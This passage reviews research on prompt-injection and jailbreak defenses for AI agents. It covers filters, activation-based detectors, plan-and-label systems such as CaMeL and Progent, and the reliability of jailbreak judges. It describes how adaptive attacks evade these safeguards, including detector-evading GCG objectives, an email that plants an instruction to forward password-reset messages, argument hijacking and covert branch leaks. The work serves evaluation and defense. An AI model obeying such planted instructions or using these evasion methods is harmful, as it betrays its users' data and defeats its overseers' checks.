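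These filters rely on planted instructions looking different from ordinary text, but many of the successful attacks read like the notes people leave in calendars and shared files, such as a remark that some office procedure accompanies the task at hand. Whether such a note is an attack depends on what the user asked for and who wrote it, and the filter sees only the text, which doesn't show either. Blocking all such notes would also block many genuine ones.

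The filters' results on Gemini show this trade-off. With PromptGuard, the agent completed 72% of its 97 tasks, compared with 74% without a filter, but the ready-made attack's success rate fell only from 30% to 26%. Protect AI's detector cut that rate from 30% to 15%, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks. The search still succeeded against both filters in at least 90% of scenarios. It also succeeded against Model Armor in 90% of scenarios, and the agent completed 59% of its tasks with that filter.

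PIGuard was the only add-on that resisted attacks on every base model. On Gemini, it stopped the ready-made attack and limited the search to success in 71% of scenarios. On the other three models, the search succeeded in 49% to 64% of scenarios, in each case at least 26 points lower than without a defense. However, PIGuard cut Gemini's utility to 39%, the same as Protect AI's detector, although its designers had tried to reduce false alarms. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would still resist attacks if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. That seems right, since an attacker has less ordinary text to imitate when the filter blocks much of it.

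*PIArena*'s designers, testing eight defenses on thirteen sets of questions, summaries and coding tasks, found that PIGuard cost almost nothing in utility: 72%, compared with 74% for the undefended model. The difference probably lies in the tasks. Most of PIArena's tasks involve one passage of text, while an agent in AgentDojo may read several emails or files to finish a single task, and losing any of them can ruin it. If a filter wrongly blocks a share $f$ of clean texts and a task needs $k$ of them, the agent gets everything it needs with probability

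$$(1-f)^k.$$

With $f=10\%$ and $k=6$, this is about 53%. A false-alarm rate that sounds acceptable for a chatbot can therefore be ruinous for an agent.

Filters offered no better protection in PIArena. A ready-made attack succeeded in 22% of cases against PIGuard and 25% against PromptGuard. When an attacking model rewrote its text in response to the defense, the rates rose to 79% and 92%. The rate with no defense was 99%, so PromptGuard lowered it by only seven points, and it also reduced utility by eight points.

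A filter can also raise many false alarms despite a high AUC, a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen contaminated text a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Jia and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 for PromptGuard on one benchmark, yet the filter flagged 89% of the clean texts. This can happen when clean texts score high and contaminated texts score slightly higher, because the filter's threshold is then too low to separate them. Jia and colleagues tested the original PromptGuard. Nasr and colleagues tested its successor, which errs in the opposite direction by letting most attacks through.

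Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several guardrails used together, so stacking filters doesn't solve the problem. The four filters here are fixed classifiers, whereas developers can update systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as new attacks appear.

### How much depends on the base model

With no defense, the search succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini and 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini. Of the six add-on defenses, only PIGuard lowered the success rate on Gemini by as much as that 25-point difference. The finding that attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against most defenses therefore holds for Gemini and the two Llama models, but not for GPT-5 Mini, where the search's success rate was at most 81% against each of the six.

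The 81% is for Protect AI's detector. It is higher than the figure for GPT-5 Mini without a defense, but the two aren't quite comparable. The detector sometimes mistook private data for an attack and deleted it. When the attacker's goal was to get that data, the goal became impossible, so Nasr and colleagues excluded it.

Static tests can also make a defense look effective when the robustness comes from the underlying model, as happens with GPT-5 Mini. AgentDojo's ready-made attack never worked on this model, with or without a defense, so even a useless filter would have had an attack success rate of zero. To show that a defense works, a paper needs to compare the same base model with and without it, using an attack that can beat the undefended model.

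Spotlighting seems to be a partial exception, because it reduced the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% but left it at 99% on the other three models. With 80 scenarios, chance would rarely produce a 28-point difference, although the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary between runs. Perhaps markers help only when the developer has trained the model to respect them, but that is a guess. Nasr and colleagues expected that more runs of the search would eventually beat GPT-5 Mini as well. Later attacks partly support this expectation: GPT-Red usually beat the newer GPT-5.1, and Yin and colleagues' attacker usually beat GPT-5.6-Luna.

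The organizers of the human contest also recorded the share of all submissions that worked with and without each defense. In the Spotlighting challenge without the defense, 28.8% of submissions worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.2% to 0.5% worked on GPT-5 Mini, depending on how long GPT-5 Mini reasoned. This difference between the models is far larger than the effect of any defense in the contest.

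The contest tested Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector in six model settings each. In 16 of these 24 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the share was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. This doesn't mean that the defenses helped attackers, because different people may have tried the two versions, and some submitted the same text repeatedly. But if any of these defenses had made a large difference, it should have shown up more consistently.

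PIArena tested ten undefended models on reading questions, with planted text that simply asked the model to do the attacker's task. The attack succeeded in 31% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92% on GPT-4o, with most other models above 70%. The rate for GPT-5 was 70%, even though a smaller version had resisted AgentDojo's template every time. The attacker's goal probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. PIArena's attacker wants the answer to contain something such as a phishing link or a false error message, whereas AgentDojo's wants the agent to take an action such as sending an email, which a model may be more likely to treat as suspicious. A model's robustness on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its robustness on another.

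The table also separates base models from defenses too sharply. When OpenAI trains a model to resist injections before releasing it, that training is itself a defense, and anyone who builds on the model gets it automatically.

### Defenses that read the model's internal activity

Jailbreak detectors can look inside the model instead of at the text. JBShield computes two scores from the base model's internal state as it reads a prompt. One, $s_t$, measures how much the prompt resembles harmful requests (the "toxic" score). The other, $s_j$, measures how much it resembles known jailbreaks. JBShield raises an alarm only if both scores reach their thresholds:

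$$s_t \ge T_t \quad\text{and}\quad s_j \ge T_j.$$

The detector's designers reported that GCG never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, even when they changed GCG's objective to attack the detector. They didn't describe that objective in detail. Derya and Sunar could find no public code for it either, so they designed their own attacks.

An attacker can evade this rule by lowering only one of the two scores. Derya and Sunar tested three objectives for GCG on 100 HarmBench requests. When they optimized the suffix only to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, JBShield caught nearly all of these attacks, and the attack success rate was 6.1%. The rate rose to 50% when they optimized only to lower the toxic score, and to 53.4% when they combined the two objectives. With the combined objective, the jailbreak score was still high enough to meet its half of the rule every time.

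These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no usable suffix. The 50% refers to 94 requests and the 53.4% to 88, and both work out to 47 successes out of the original 100. By this count, the combined attack did no better than attacking the detector alone, although Derya and Sunar argue that the combination is necessary. JBShield fails against both attacks. It also has a component that steers the model's internal state toward safe behavior, and with that in place the combined attack still succeeded in 30.7% of cases. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't fix the problem.

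Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal state largely controls whether it refuses. RTV measures how closely the model's state aligns with this direction at three layers and for the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then measures the distance between these numbers and two typical patterns, one for harmless requests ($d_+$) and one for openly harmful ones ($d_-$), allowing for how much the numbers normally vary. The alarm goes off when

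$$\min(d_+,d_-) > T.$$

An openly harmful request passes this check, since the base model should refuse it anyway. RTV flags prompts that resemble neither pattern, because an attack that suppresses refusal tends to push the state into an unusual region. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had built against JBShield.

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, weights and threshold. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed about 13 times as many optimization steps as the attack on JBShield. About 95% of the prompts got the base model to comply, so the low success rate was due to the detector. They explain that the attacker's two aims conflict, because jailbreaking the model means pushing its state away from the pattern for harmless requests, while evading RTV means keeping it close.

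This is a more serious test than most new defenses get, but Derya and Sunar ran it on their own defense and on a single model. They also optimized only suffixes, while RTV seems weaker against fluent prompts. It caught just 58% of prompts from PAIR, which has a language model write natural-sounding jailbreaks, and 72% of those from AutoDAN, another automated attack. An attacker who adapted such prompts to RTV might do much better than 7%. Derya and Sunar also mention earlier work that defeated similar detectors by changing the model's input numbers directly, but they didn't try this attack on RTV.

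Attention Tracker applies the same general idea to injections. It monitors whether the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to different parts of the text, shifts from the user's instruction to the planted one. Jia and colleagues measured a perfect AUC of 1.00 on both of their benchmarks, but at its working threshold the filter missed 69% of contaminated texts on one of them. They then attacked it with GCG, using a loss with two parts:

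$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{detect}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{detect}}$ measures how likely the filter is to flag the text, $\ell_{\text{task}}$ measures how unlikely the model is to do the attacker's task, and $\alpha$ balances the two. When the attack could rewrite both its opening and its instruction, the filter missed 96% of contaminated texts on one benchmark and all of them on the other. Every text that got past the filter also made the model do the attacker's task.

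In PIArena, by contrast, attacks succeeded only 1% of the time against Attention Tracker. But the filter also blocked nearly all the clean text, which reduced average utility from 74% to 15%. PIArena's attack had only black-box access, while Jia and colleagues used gradients.

### Partial exceptions

SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, came closest to withstanding an independent adaptive test. In PIArena, the ready-made attack succeeded in 7% of cases and the adaptive attack in 21%, compared with 99% for the undefended model. The defense lowered utility without any attack from 74% to 58%. The loss was much greater on some tasks, such as code completion, where the score fell from 0.61 to 0.22.

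A stronger attacker could probably do better than 21%. PIArena's attack used a small 4-billion-parameter language model to rewrite the text, starting from ten fixed strategies. Nasr and colleagues gave their search a much more capable model and 800 queries per scenario, and it beat the closely related Meta SecAlign almost every time. PIArena's result is good evidence that this kind of training makes attacks that use little compute less effective, with some loss of utility.

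Other defenses in PIArena lost more of their protection under adaptive attack. PISanitizer, which cleans suspicious text before the model reads it, did not reduce utility and cut the ready-made attack's success rate from 72% to 4%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time. With DataFilter, the success rate rose from 22% for the ready-made attack to 58% for the adaptive one, and with PromptArmor it rose from 58% to 92%. On two older benchmarks with fixed attacks, DataFilter had held the rate to 7% and 1%, which would have made prompt injection look nearly solved.

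PIArena also tested planted text that contained no instruction. The model had to answer a question using retrieved documents, and the attacker added a false statement that supported a wrong answer. The attack succeeded in 81% of cases with no defense, 81% with PIGuard, 58% with SecAlign++ and 44% with Data Sentinel. Attention Tracker reduced the success rate to 1%, but with it the system answered none of the questions correctly, even without an attack.

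Such a text contains no command for a retrained model to ignore or a filter to find. To stop the attack, the system would have to judge whether the statement is true, which it often can't do from the documents it has. PIArena suggests that future defenses check the content itself and add system-level safeguards.

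## Defenses that limit what an agent can do

System-level defenses assume that planted text may fool the model, and they restrict what it can do afterwards. Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a web form and the database would run them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that engineers solved it by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the user's input, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. Ordinary language lacks the grammar that separates commands from data in a database query, so the designers of these defenses build the separation outside the model.

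### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize today's emails and send the summary to Priya, a colleague. One email comes from an attacker and asks any AI system reading it to forward the user's latest password-reset message to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the emails and then decides what to do next, so the planted text can affect the decision. A system with a full set of protections works differently:

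1. Plan: a planner model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, which fetches the emails, has them summarized and sends the result to Priya.
2. Read: a second model, the reader, receives the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can only return text.
3. Label: an ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and attaches labels to every value. The labels record where the value came from and who may see it.
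4. Check: before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

The split between planner and reader is called the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It prevents the forwarding because the plan contains no such step and no email can change the plan. But *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of these designs, points out that planted text can still make the reader's answer wrong, and that the plan will then use that answer. Here the reader might copy the password-reset message into the summary, which would then go to Priya. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to "whoever organized the meeting", the address would also come from an email, and the attacker might be able to choose it. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses the term argument hijacking for attacks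 like this, in which the agent calls the right tool with the attacker's parameters.

Labels address this second problem. When the interpreter combines values, the result inherits the restrictions on all of them. If $R(a)$ is the set of people who may read $a$, then a text made from $a$ and $b$ has the readers

$$R(a)\cap R(b).$$

A policy for sending email could require that the address came from the user and that the recipient belongs to $R(\text{body})$, the set of people allowed to read the body. If only the user may read the password-reset message, only the user may read a summary made from it, so the policy stops the summary from going to Priya. The policy works however the attacker words the email. It also applies when there is no attack, so it can block a summary that the user wanted to send.

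### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has all four steps. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, the planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and the labels list each value's sources and permitted readers. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by their threat model succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

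FIDES, which Costa and colleagues present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks labels. Once a planner has read untrusted text, all its output counts as untrusted, and the policy can refuse its sensitive calls. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planner where it can. Costa and colleagues report a modest loss of utility on AgentDojo. They also deliberately accept some leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that FIDES doesn't track secrets that affect which branch of a program runs. FIDES also has an option to let through values with few possible answers, such as yes or no, on the reasoning that an attacker can't do much with them. Costa and colleagues left this option off in their own tests.

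Progent, by Shi and colleagues (2025), is easier to add to an existing agent because it doesn't separate planner and reader. The agent reads everything, but each tool call is checked against rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, and any call that matches no rule fails. In the example, the rules might permit reading email but sending it only to Priya. An ordinary program enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and updates them as the agent works, and attackers may be able to influence that model. Progent also doesn't track where an argument came from, so its rules can fix the recipient of the summary but can't detect a secret in the body.

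### Why Nasr and colleagues left plan-first defenses out

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and two other defenses that plan before reading, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they selected. The attacker's goal in those scenarios usually required an extra tool call, and planted text can't add a call to an existing plan. They add that such defenses are not a complete solution, since they suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. For a proper test, they suggest scenarios in which the agent's next step depends partly on what it reads.

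The argument is sound for the scenarios the paper used, but it doesn't cover Progent, whose agent reads untrusted text before choosing its actions. Five of the paper's fourteen authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, also designed CaMeL, so tests by other people are especially useful.

### A small adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this kind. They ran Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the author of the rules. For the banking, Slack and workspace settings, they paired the first eight user tasks with every attacker task and repeated the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorized, to persuade the model to update the rules and permit it. The table shows the average percentage of pairings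 in which the attack succeeded, and the last row gives the share of user tasks completed under attack.

| | No defense, ready-made attack | Progent, ready-made attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean ASR | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean utility | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped against the ready-made attack. The result for the adaptive attack is harder to interpret. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, and they didn't run it against the undefended agent, so it's unclear whether the attack was strong. They wrote one template by hand and didn't optimize it. The result varied little across three runs, so it is repeatable, but it is little evidence of how Progent would do against other attacks. The Workspace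 results don't help compare defenses, because the small model ignored the planted text when its task was only to read and report. Without Workspace, the three mean success rates would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

Narisetty and colleagues state most of these limits and call the result consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to beat, which is fair, although the evidence is thin. Progent's designers had found similar success rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive attacks on the rule-updating model, with GPT-4o as the agent. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in the LaunchSafe study.

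### A broader test, and its price

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, attacked ten defenses on five base models. In each of six rounds, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, guesses why they failed and writes a new one. The model is told only how many times each text succeeded, not which defense is in place. The researchers tested the attack on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, with utility measured without an attack. DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and has a language model judge any departures, while ROPE blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted text. PIGuard, a filter, is included for comparison.

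| Defense | AgentDojo: utility | Ready-made attack | Adaptive attack | AgentDyn: utility | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 59% | 52% | 47% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 44% | 0% | 28% | 25% | 15% |
| Progent | 63% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 3% | 6% | 18% | 8% |
| ROPE | 60% | 6% | 4% | 43% | 3% |
| CaMeL | 26% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Some adaptive figures are lower than the ready-made ones because Ma and colleagues didn't let the search return any of the attacks it had started from. A real attacker could use whichever kind of attack worked better.

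The system-level defenses held up far better than PIGuard. Across the five models, the adaptive attack succeeded against CaMeL in 0% to 1.8% of AgentDojo cases. It roughly doubled the success rate against DRIFT, perhaps because DRIFT relies partly on a model's judgment, which new wording can sway. But the attacker didn't know the defense and had only six rounds, so it was much weaker than the attackers Nasr and colleagues used. The results show that rewording an injection rarely gets past these systems, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker who has read the policy. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so ROPE's good results need an independent check.

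CaMeL lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the base model, far more than the seven points its designers had reported. They had used o3, a stronger OpenAI model that probably writes better programs as the planner, but the gap is too large to disregard. Progent lowered the rate by only 4 to 11 points.

AgentDojo favors defenses that plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require this, and all involve helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. A plan written beforehand can't include a step that the agent learns about only during the task. CaMeL completed none of these tasks. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that is easy to achieve when an agent completes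 no tasks.

Progent failed differently, by blocking the user's tasks more often than attacks. In AgentDyn's everyday-life tasks, an agent using Progent with GPT-4o-mini completed 5% of the user's tasks, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.5% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute the lost utility to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for many tools. AgentDyn offers about 33 tools per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

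### What an adaptive attacker would look for

Hundreds of attempts can wear down a filter or a retrained model, but not a fixed rule. If the policy forbids sending mail to any address that the user didn't supply, the 800th text fails just as the first did. The attacker has to look for something the rule permits. Let $H$ be the sequences of actions that would harm the user, $P$ those that the policy permits, and $C$ those that planted text can cause. An attack exists if

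$$H\cap P\cap C\neq\varnothing.$$

A tester who only rewrites the injection is exploring $C$. Under Kerckhoffs's principle the policy is public, so the tester should start by reading it and listing the harmful actions in $P$.

These defenses will permit some actions by mistake. People wrote CaMeL's policies for each AgentDojo setting, and a model writes Progent's, so either may permit too much. The labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted can also be wrong. If a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, the system treats it as the user's own words. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that someone forgot to label.

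Rules are also hard to write when a tool can do almost anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the effect of a mouse click depends on what is on the screen. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style check and Progent on agents that run shell commands, and neither measurably improved security. These results apply only to the paper's own adaptations, which left out most of CaMeL, but they are a reason not to assume that results from AgentDojo carry over.

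Other harmful actions remain possible because the agent needs the permissions they use. An assistant allowed to email Priya can also send her a misleading summary, and CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop attacks whose only effect is on the text the user reads. An assistant asked to pay a bill must take the amount and account number from the bill, which the attacker may have written. A strict policy blocks the payment or asks the user, while a loose one allows it even if the money goes to the attacker.

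Secrets can also escape through the choice between two permitted actions. For example, a plan might send Priya "yes" if the reader finds that a reply is needed and "no" otherwise. Both words come from the plan, so neither carries a restrictive label, but planted text can make the reader's answer depend on a private message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tracking labels through data but not through branches misses this leak. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so an attacker who could see the answers would need about 20 of them to learn a six-digit code ($\log_2 10^6\approx 20$). The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind in CaMeL itself.

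Narisetty and colleagues say the next experiment should be an attack that uses only authorized actions, and this seems the most important one to run. Using an optimizer to improve the wording of requests for forbidden calls would be a poor substitute.

The hardest cases are tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads, such as "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar". Ma and colleagues found that undefended agents were most vulnerable when the user let outside content determine the action. Their attack beat Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash in 5 of 24 such cases, while the ready-made attack succeeded in 1. The numbers are small, but they suggest that testers should look at these tasks. CaMeL and some similar systems handle them by asking the user to approve the action. An attacker can then try to deceive the user, and people who see many requests stop reading them. A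 test therefore also needs to count how often the system asks, as Narisetty and colleagues' protocol does.

AgentDyn contains the kind of scenario that Nasr and colleagues recommend for testing plan-first defenses. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of that part of their study because it would have needed many new policies.

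## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Computing an attack success rate (ASR) requires deciding whether each attempt succeeded. In agent tests such as AgentDojo, a program can often check this, while jailbreaks need a judge to rate the reply.

A program that checks whether an attack succeeded can detect only the outcomes its author thought of. If the attacker wants a file sent to a certain address and the agent posts it in a public channel instead, the program may record a failed attack. A language model can interpret the evidence more flexibly. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, a model judged each run from the task, the log of the agent's actions, its final response and the files it had produced. Human reviewers who didn't know the model's verdicts agreed with 96 out of 100. In the other four, the model had reported a success that the reviewers rejected. This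 kind of judge mostly has to find an action in a log, which is easier than judging whether a text is harmful.

### From refusal phrases to graded scores

The 2023 paper that introduced the GCG attack counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained none of the stock refusal phrases on a list. According to the survey by Mazeika and colleagues, other early testers had GPT-4 judge the replies, read the replies themselves or trained a small classifier. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained their own classifier on GPT-4's judgments, and it agreed with human labels about as well as GPT-4 did.

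*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges with human labels. GPT-4 agreed with people 88% of the time and the GCG paper's phrase list about 80%, but the phrase list also counted 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. A classifier built on BERT, an older, much smaller language model, missed 74% of the jailbreaks. The study chose Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, because it raised the fewest false alarms. That is the cautious choice for evaluating a new attack, because false alarms inflate its measured success rate. For a new defense, the cautious choice is a judge that misses few jailbreaks, since every miss makes the defense look stronger.

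StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, scores each reply from 0 to 1 instead of labeling it a success or failure. A refusal scores 0. Other replies score higher the more specific and convincing they are, so a vague or incoherent one gets little credit. To report an ASR, the tester still has to choose a threshold above which a reply counts as a success.

### Harmless answers counted as harmful

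Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested how well such judges work on the output of attacks. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and had people rate 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. The raters considered 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round. It also reports that the number of answers falls steadily from the most harmless rating to the most harmful, which rules out a harmful majority of 78%.)

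Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, on which guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests.

This chance-level result applies only to difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals. On less selected material, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 82% of the time in one setting and 90% in another. But an attack that produces thousands of answers counts as successful because of the few that a judge flags, and judges are least reliable on those answers.

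The largest error comes from the human study in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, which reports that judges can overstate the ASR by up to 213%. That figure is for one pairing, Circuit Breakers against the diffusion attack that IHO starts from, before any training. StrongREJECT put the ASR at 36.7%, even with a strict threshold of 0.8. One of the paper's authors read all 65 flagged answers without knowing which attack or defense had produced them, and arrived at 11.7% for this pairing. With 60 behaviors, those rates would be 22 and 7 successes. The judge's figure was about three times the reader's, but the numbers are small and there was only one reader.

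Judges can also miss harmful answers. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 verdicts and found 10 false alarms and 26 harmful answers that the judge had missed, about 13% of all the harmful ones. Newer judges also disagree with one another. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored the same multi-turn jailbreaks with two recent judges, and the resulting success rates differed by about 30% for two of the target models.

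### Attacks that raise the score without doing harm

An attack that keeps trying until a judge labels an answer harmful will find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested, sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies of a request and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives. Across several attacks, they also found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed mostly flat as optimization continued.

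Graded scores can also mislead, because the average can rise while high scores become rarer. IHO's designers trained the language model behind the PAIR attack to raise its StrongREJECT score against Circuit Breakers. The average score on the training behaviors rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but the share of behaviors with an answer above 0.8 fell. They suspect that the attacker had learned to ask for milder things, which the defended model provided more often.

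Even a test for a fixed phrase, like the one in the StruQ paper, can count a failed attack as a success. The planted text contains the phrase, so if the check looks for it anywhere in the reply, a model that merely repeats the planted text counts as hijacked, including one that quotes it to warn the user. The check should at least require the phrase to appear where the user's answer belongs.

### Defenses that share the judge's blind spots

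Llama Guard can serve as a filter in a product and as a judge in a test. If a tester uses it for both, with the same settings, the filter blocks exactly the answers that the judge would label harmful, so the measured attack success rate is zero even if harmful answers get through.

A filter and a judge that are only similar will have a weaker version of this problem, because different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues tested each judge on the answers that all the other judges had got wrong. Three judges with overall accuracies between 51% and 59% judged 17% to 30% of these answers correctly. This evidence is indirect, since none of the judges was acting as a defense, but a filter probably lets through much of what a judge trained on similar data overlooks.

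Defenses that change a model's style can also mislead a judge. Schwinn and colleagues cite a study in which starting an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, so a defense that makes a model more apologetic may look safer than it is. Judges' errors can also make a defense look worse. Circuit Breakers often makes a model produce gibberish instead of a refusal, and when IHO's designers tested judges, two versions of Llama Guard rated this gibberish as very harmful. Another judge, Aegis, classified empty answers as successful attacks.

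### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, under stated conditions, gets a system to do something that really counts as a success. They consider two ASRs comparable if they estimate the same kind of probability, which they call conceptual coherence, and if both tests estimate it accurately, which they call measurement validity.

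Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG had an ASR of 31%. Generation exploitation, a simpler attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings for how randomly the model picks its words, had an ASR of 89%. Huang and colleagues, who invented the simpler attack, concluded that it was more effective.

But they had generated one answer per request for GCG. For their own attack, they had used 49 settings with eight answers each, 392 in all, and let a scoring model pick the most promising one. If a request has just a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent tries is

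$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 98\%.$$

The 31% is therefore roughly the chance that one answer is harmful, and the 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 answers is. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to ranking two medical treatments by comparing the two-year survival rate for one with the three-year rate for the other. GCG had produced 500 suffixes per request before its final one, so a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 of those suffixes had worked. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these figures.

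Two tests can also count attempts in the same way and still be incomparable because of the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of success, $\mathrm{TPR}$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. With one answer per request, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

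Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. On system A, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured ASR is 46%. On system B, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. System B looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. Two systems' ASRs may therefore not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both.

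Judges can make more errors on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an example in the 2024 paper on simple adaptive attacks, which mentions that both of its judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Comparisons can also mislead when the test requests aren't clearly harmful. One large study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported an ASR above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a breach of OpenAI's policy. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy, they found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that complies with such requests hasn't necessarily failed, so a defense that blocks them may only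 make the model less useful.

### A ranking that changes with the judge

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) ran the same 250 fixed prompts on seven open models and scored the answers in two ways. A simple rule counted an answer as a success unless it contained a listed refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters. A language model, Phi-4, sorted the answers into harmful, partly harmful, refusal and confused. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

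| Model | Phrase rule | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable model by the phrase rule and the second safest by Phi-4's broader measure. Much of the difference arises because the rule's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 responses the rule counted as successful attacks were refusals of this kind, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 49 of them. Without those 49, its attack success rate by the phrase rule would be about 21%.

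The study is poor evidence about which model is safest. Niloy and Rahaman validated neither judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 had. Phi-4 was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it was one of the seven models under test. The researchers ran each prompt once and decided only after seeing the results to count partly harmful answers as successes. In the last column, every model except Mistral-7B has seven harmful answers or fewer, so the order there means little. The study does show how far a ranking can move when only the scoring changes. That conclusion doesn't depend on trusting Phi-4, because the apostrophe error is plain.

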